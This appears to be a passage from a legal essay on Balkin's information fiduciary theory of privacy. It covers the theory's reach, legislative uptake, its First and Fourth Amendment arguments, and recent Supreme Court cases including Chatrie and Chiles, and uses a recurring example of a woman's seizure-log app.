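A duty that comes from trust does not obviously apply to a company that nobody has chosen to trust. Shoppers seldom confide in a retailer, and even less often in the brokers that might buy its records. Balkin accepted a version of this limit in 2018. He did not think the theory could justify regulating how a company scores people who apply for a job or a mortgage, because they deal with the company as strangers. He proposed a separate idea for such cases, algorithmic nuisance, by analogy with pollution. Under this idea, a company that uses algorithms to judge people should not impose unjustified harms on them, such as lost opportunities.

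In *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary. He argued that the theory was more valuable as a framework for legislation than as an enforceable legal relationship. His approach would make it easier to cover more companies, because a legislature can regulate a retailer or a broker without first showing that anyone trusted it.

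Balkin dealt with the problem in 2020 by widening the theory to extend to every business that collects information from end users in return for services, whether or not those users pay. Companies would also owe duties to anyone whose data they collect in the course of their business. Tuch points out that this could cover bricks-and-mortar companies as well as technology firms.

The wider version closes much of the gap but weakens the comparison with doctors. If a woman appears in a photograph that a friend uploads, the company has her data, but she has not asked it for a service and it has not encouraged her to trust it. A doctor owes some confidentiality to people his patients tell him about, but he does not become their doctor. Solove had the same problem when he tried to extend fiduciary duties to Acxiom.

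### Uptake

In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which Pozen said would write Balkin's scholarship into federal law, and a New York privacy bill took a similar approach in 2019. But Richards and Hartzog (2022) found in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* that privacy law had not yet imposed duties of loyalty. Courts have offered little encouragement. In a 2022 data-breach case quoted in Jimerson Birr's *Data Breach Class Action Defense* (2024), a federal court in Florida held that merely receiving confidential information does not turn an arm's-length deal into a fiduciary relationship. Balkin's theory requires more than receipt, but a user who sued would have to prove the extra element. Balkin (2016) had already extended the theory to the people and companies that operate robots, algorithms and AI agents in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the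 Age of Big Data*, a lecture at Ohio State University that he published in 2017. Whitt (2021) proposed new kinds of digital fiduciary, along with personal AIs that would act for their users. More recently, Serwin and colleagues judged national privacy regulation unlikely in the near term, given the federal push toward deregulation.

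## The First Amendment argument and how it has fared

Balkin needed the comparison with doctors and lawyers for a constitutional argument. Courts let a patient sue a doctor who reveals her secrets, and he thought they should allow similar limits on companies that hold personal data. The argument has six steps:

1. The state may stop a doctor or lawyer from revealing or exploiting a client's secrets, even though a stranger might have a First Amendment right to publish the same facts.
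2. Since the facts are the same, the difference must lie in the relationship.
3. What passes between the two people in such a relationship is not public discourse, meaning speech addressed to the public at large, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.
4. New relationships of trust can arise as society changes.
5. Many companies that collect personal data have created such relationships with their users.
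6. The state may therefore put reasonable limits on how those companies collect, use and sell what they learn from users.

Suppose a woman has epilepsy. A stranger who sees her have a seizure in the street can tell his friends, and he may have a First Amendment right to write about it online. Her neurologist also knows about her seizures, but she can sue him if he tells her employer. She also logs her seizures in a phone app. If the app's maker deals with her at arm's length, it can sell the log to a car insurer unless it has promised not to, and it can challenge a statute banning the sale as a restriction on speech. Balkin would treat the company like the neurologist, because she trusted it with the log to get a service.

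This conclusion needs more support than the idea of public discourse, because a letter between friends is not public discourse either, yet the state may not censor it. The neurologist differs from a friend because his patient depends on his skill and cannot check his work. When Balkin restated the argument in 2018, he cited the constitutional scholar Robert Post, who wrote that the law treats people as equal and autonomous within public discourse but commonly treats them as dependent and vulnerable outside it. The argument therefore works only for companies whose users depend on them.

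### From the post to the article

Most of these steps were already in the 2014 post. Balkin wrote there that the professional's duty "trumps the interest in freedom of expression" in this context. He added that the First and Fourth Amendments cannot determine, in the abstract, which companies are fiduciaries. People must judge which modern social roles resemble the traditional ones before they can apply the amendments.

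This order could give lawmakers too much power. A legislature might declare newspapers the fiduciaries of the people they write about and then forbid them to print anything unwelcome. Balkin guards against this by requiring that the role involve the kind of trust people place in a professional, and people have usually not confided in the newspapers that write about them. But this safeguard works only if judges decide for themselves whether the relationship resembles a professional one.

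Balkin also anticipated the objection that only professions older than the First Amendment (ratified in 1791), such as law and medicine, fall outside its usual protection. He replied that some professions and fiduciary duties arose much later. He preferred to judge a business by the role it plays, however new it is.

In his 2016 article, Balkin feared that data companies would use freedom of speech against regulation, as businesses had once used freedom of contract. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract, and judges used similar reasoning against other economic laws for three decades.

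The article also introduced the idea of public discourse, which the post does not mention. Balkin drew on cases about professional speech, which is what a professional says to a client while providing a service. In one of them, *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Securities and Exchange Commission had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's investment advisory firm after his criminal convictions and tried to stop him from publishing stock newsletters. The Court ruled for Lowe based on the wording of the statute, while Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, would have ruled for him under the First Amendment. White thought the state could regulate someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client, but Lowe had no such personal connection with his readers.

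*Lowe* gives Balkin only limited support. White wrote for three justices about the advice a professional gives a client, whereas a company that sells a seizure log discloses a client's secret to someone else. Balkin covered both situations by arguing that neither professional advice nor client confidences are part of public discourse. On TeachPrivacy, Solove quotes the article's modest conclusion that the First Amendment permits "somewhat greater regulation" of information fiduciaries than of other people and businesses.

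### Laws the argument would not save

Balkin thinks the Constitution allows less regulation of online companies than of doctors and lawyers, so the lighter duties he proposes for these companies reflect a constitutional limit as well as a policy choice. By his reasoning, a court might strike down a law that required a search engine to look after its users' health as a doctor would.

The argument also does not support a law that would stop a passerby or a newspaper from reporting the woman's seizure. A data broker that guessed her condition from shopping records is a stranger to her too, so the argument does not cover it either. Balkin uses a different argument to defend rules for companies that score strangers, saying that the rules target discrimination and manipulation in the companies' decisions.

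Balkin's 2018 rule that the duties run with the data covers only people who receive data by contract, so it would not reach a journalist who got the seizure log from a leaker. Balkin also argued on his blog, Balkinization (2018), that Facebook's data mostly concern the private affairs of private people. He cited *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the Court gave a credit report less protection than it gives to speech on public matters. But that report was false, whereas the seizure log is true. This argument also depends on what the information is about, so it is open to Volokh's objection that a legislature could use the same reasoning to ban other speech of no public concern. Balkin's original argument avoided that objection because it relied on the relationship between the parties.

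A privacy law can also fail because it favors some speakers over others. Suppose a state let the app's maker sell seizure logs to charities but not to drug companies, because legislators disliked drug advertising. The company's relationship with the woman is the same whoever buys the logs, so that relationship can't justify treating the buyers differently. The state's law would have the same problem as Vermont's in *Sorrell*.

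Political advertising is a difficult case. Rhum (2021), in *Information Fiduciaries and Political Microtargeting*, proposed federal legislation that would impose fiduciary duties on online services, partly to curb campaigns' use of personal data to target small groups of voters. A campaign's message is public discourse, but the campaign may choose its audience using data that users shared in confidence. Balkin's argument might support a rule against using a seizure log to pick out voters, but not a rule about what the message may say. Even the rule about data is risky, because the Court in *Sorrell* objected to a law that kept data from marketers in order to make their speech less effective.

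### Police and the Fourth Amendment

In 2014, Balkin applied similar reasoning to police requests for data, proposing an exception to the third-party doctrine of *Smith v. Maryland* for information fiduciaries. If a company has a duty to keep its users' confidences, users can reasonably expect it not to give their information to the police. A police request would then count as a search and might require a warrant. As a milder alternative, he suggested requiring the police to have a sufficiently good reason. In the 2015 abstract, he claimed this protection for "at least some of the information" that users share.

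The proposal had some precedent in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where the Supreme Court held that hospital patients can reasonably expect staff not to share their test results with nonmedical personnel without their consent. But *United States v. Miller* was an obstacle, because it held that the third-party doctrine applies even when a customer trusts the bank.

The Court has since narrowed the doctrine for a different reason. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government conducted a search when it obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had used. According to *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), obtaining as little as seven days of records was enough to count as a search, and the Court emphasized how revealing such data are and how large a part phones play in modern life. It did not rely on any duty that the phone company owed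 its customers.

The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, police served Google with a geofence warrant, a warrant for data on phones that were near a place at a particular time. The government argued, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026), that Chatrie had voluntarily let Google collect this short-term location data and so had no reasonable expectation of privacy in it.

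The Court disagreed by six votes to three, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phone's location, even if a technology company holds the records and the police want only those from a short period. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

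*Chatrie* brings the law closer to the result Balkin wanted. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the majority thought users had not truly shared the data with Google and saw it as their own. CyberScoop reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same outcome by treating the data as Chatrie's personal property. His reasoning is closer to Laudon's idea that people own information about themselves than to Balkin's idea of a duty.

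The two approaches would protect different records. If police ask the app's maker where the woman's phone was, *Chatrie* protects her, presumably even if a company she had never heard of held the records. If they ask for her seizure log, she has to persuade a court to extend the ruling to that type of record. Balkin's theory could protect both her location and her log if the app's maker holds them, but not if the holder owes her no duty. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the decision would send "seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law, so the Court's approach may extend well beyond location.

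### Is the argument necessary?

Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, holds that most data privacy law is constitutional anyway. In *Data Privacy Speech and the Right to Be Forgotten After Sorrell* (2013), he conceded that suits against the press for printing embarrassing truths are largely inconsistent with the First Amendment. But he distinguished them from rules about credit records, video rentals and what people tell lawyers and doctors. He regards most regulation of data as ordinary commercial regulation and thinks Vermont lost *Sorrell* because it drafted its law badly. If all data were speech, companies could challenge almost any economic law that affects data.

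If Richards is right, a state could forbid the sale of seizure logs without showing that the woman trusted anyone, and could apply the same rule to data brokers. Balkin was less confident that courts would agree. In *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age* (2018), he predicted that companies would probably challenge any comprehensive federal privacy law on free-speech grounds. He cited *U.S. West v. FCC* (1999), in which a federal appeals court treated limits on the use of telephone customers' data as a restriction on commercial speech.

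Harold Feld drew the opposite lesson from later telephone cases. In his essay for the LPE Project, he cited two 2009 decisions in which another appeals court accepted consumer protection and competition as sufficient reasons for rules on customer data. He agreed with Balkin that the First Amendment mainly protects speech addressed to the public. But he saw no clear advantage in a new fiduciary duty over an ordinary privacy statute, because the law already requires warranties and disclosures in private transactions without raising free-speech concerns.

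Balkin's 2014 post allowed legislatures and agencies to define the duties, and his argument depends on the relationship, whichever branch of government recognizes it. Feld assumed instead that Balkin expected duties created by judges to fare better than statutes. Feld is more convincing in saying that many privacy statutes would survive without Balkin's argument. The conflicting results in the telephone cases suggest that the argument is still useful as a safeguard in case judges treat the sale of data as speech.

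Khan and Pozen doubted that the First Amendment argument would work, calling its constitutional benefit "probably chimerical" in light of the Court's free-speech decisions. They also questioned why opponents of a new *Lochner* would want to justify regulation by fiduciary duties. A state that defends its privacy law as an exception for relationships of trust comes close to conceding that other sales of data are protected speech, which would help data brokers.

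Another essay in the same symposium, LPE Project's *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, was more sympathetic. It suggested that Balkin might be offering a new rationale for consumer protection laws whose older justifications had weakened as the Court grew more hostile to regulating speech.

### Advice and secrets after *NIFLA* and *Chiles*

The Supreme Court has since undermined part of Balkin's argument. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California defended a law that required crisis pregnancy centers, which oppose abortion, to give clients certain information. The state argued that the law regulated professional speech, but the Court refused to treat such speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

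The Court did recognize that the state has more freedom when it requires professionals to disclose uncontroversial facts in commercial speech, and when it regulates conduct in ways that incidentally affect what they say. It also left open whether a state could justify another exception by proving a long tradition of regulation. In his "Second Gilded Age" lecture, published that December, Balkin listed *NIFLA* among recent decisions that critics thought favored corporations, but he set those decisions aside as outside his subject.

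*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) weakened the argument more. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them, challenged a state law against conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court ruled for her on 31 March by eight votes to one. Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint because it let a counselor help a client accept being gay but not try to change. The lower courts should therefore have scrutinized the law more rigorously.

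Gorsuch repeated that licensed professionals have much the same speech rights as everyone else. He also rejected Colorado's comparison with malpractice suits, because a patient suing for malpractice must prove that a breach of duty injured her, but Colorado could punish a counselor without such proof. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, quoted White's opinion in *Lowe* to argue that a state may still regulate a profession whose work involves speech. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted that the ruling could significantly limit professional-speech defenses of other medical regulations.

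Both cases were about what clients are told, not about keeping their secrets. California required the centers to tell their clients certain things, and Colorado restricted what counselors could say to theirs. A similar law for the woman with epilepsy would regulate what her neurologist may tell her about treatment. A duty of confidentiality stops him from telling her employer about her condition, whatever his opinions about epilepsy.

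Haupt (2019) argues in *Licensing Knowledge* that the First Amendment should protect professional advice to keep the knowledge that clients receive accurate. This reason does not apply when a doctor sells a patient's file, because the patient learns nothing from the sale. She may also tell her doctor less if she fears that he will sell what she says. Balkin can therefore give up his claim that states may freely regulate advice and still defend duties of confidentiality.

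*Chiles* is a greater threat to Balkin's claim that new relationships of trust can qualify. Gorsuch demanded evidence of a specific historical tradition and noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976. He also refused to let Colorado combine separate traditions into a broader category of less protected speech. Balkin had answered the objection about 1791 with a functional analogy, which the Court now seems unlikely to accept without historical support. The app's maker could argue that states have long required doctors and lawyers to keep secrets but have no tradition of requiring the same of apps.

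A state would have a better reply than Colorado did in *Chiles*. Solove notes on TeachPrivacy that courts have required banks and schools to keep personal information confidential, so the tradition extends beyond doctors and lawyers. A general ban on selling seizure logs would also be viewpoint-neutral. Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that a viewpoint-neutral law about speech in doctors' and counselors' offices would raise a harder question, because it might carry little risk of censorship. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson all seem open to such laws, which leaves them two votes short of a majority.

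Duties of loyalty are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than duties of confidentiality. A state that forbids the app's maker to use the seizure log to charge the woman more for her subscription is regulating a business practice, but a state that tells a social network which posts it may recommend to her is regulating what the network shows people. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Court treated selecting and arranging users' posts for a feed as expression. Zittrain anticipated this difficulty in 2014, when he proposed that companies voluntarily give up ideological personalization.

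Balkin offered another route in his 2020 reply to critics (abstract reproduced in Barnold Law, 2020). He argued that the First Amendment does not require the full legal immunity that online services have for what their users post. He called this immunity a subsidy and proposed requiring companies to accept that they are information fiduciaries in exchange for it.

This proposal does not depend on how courts classify professional speech, but the Constitution limits the conditions the government may attach to a benefit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court held that Congress could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight AIDS. A requirement to keep users' secrets is probably safer, since it does not make a company endorse anything. Limits on which posts a company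 may recommend would be harder to defend.
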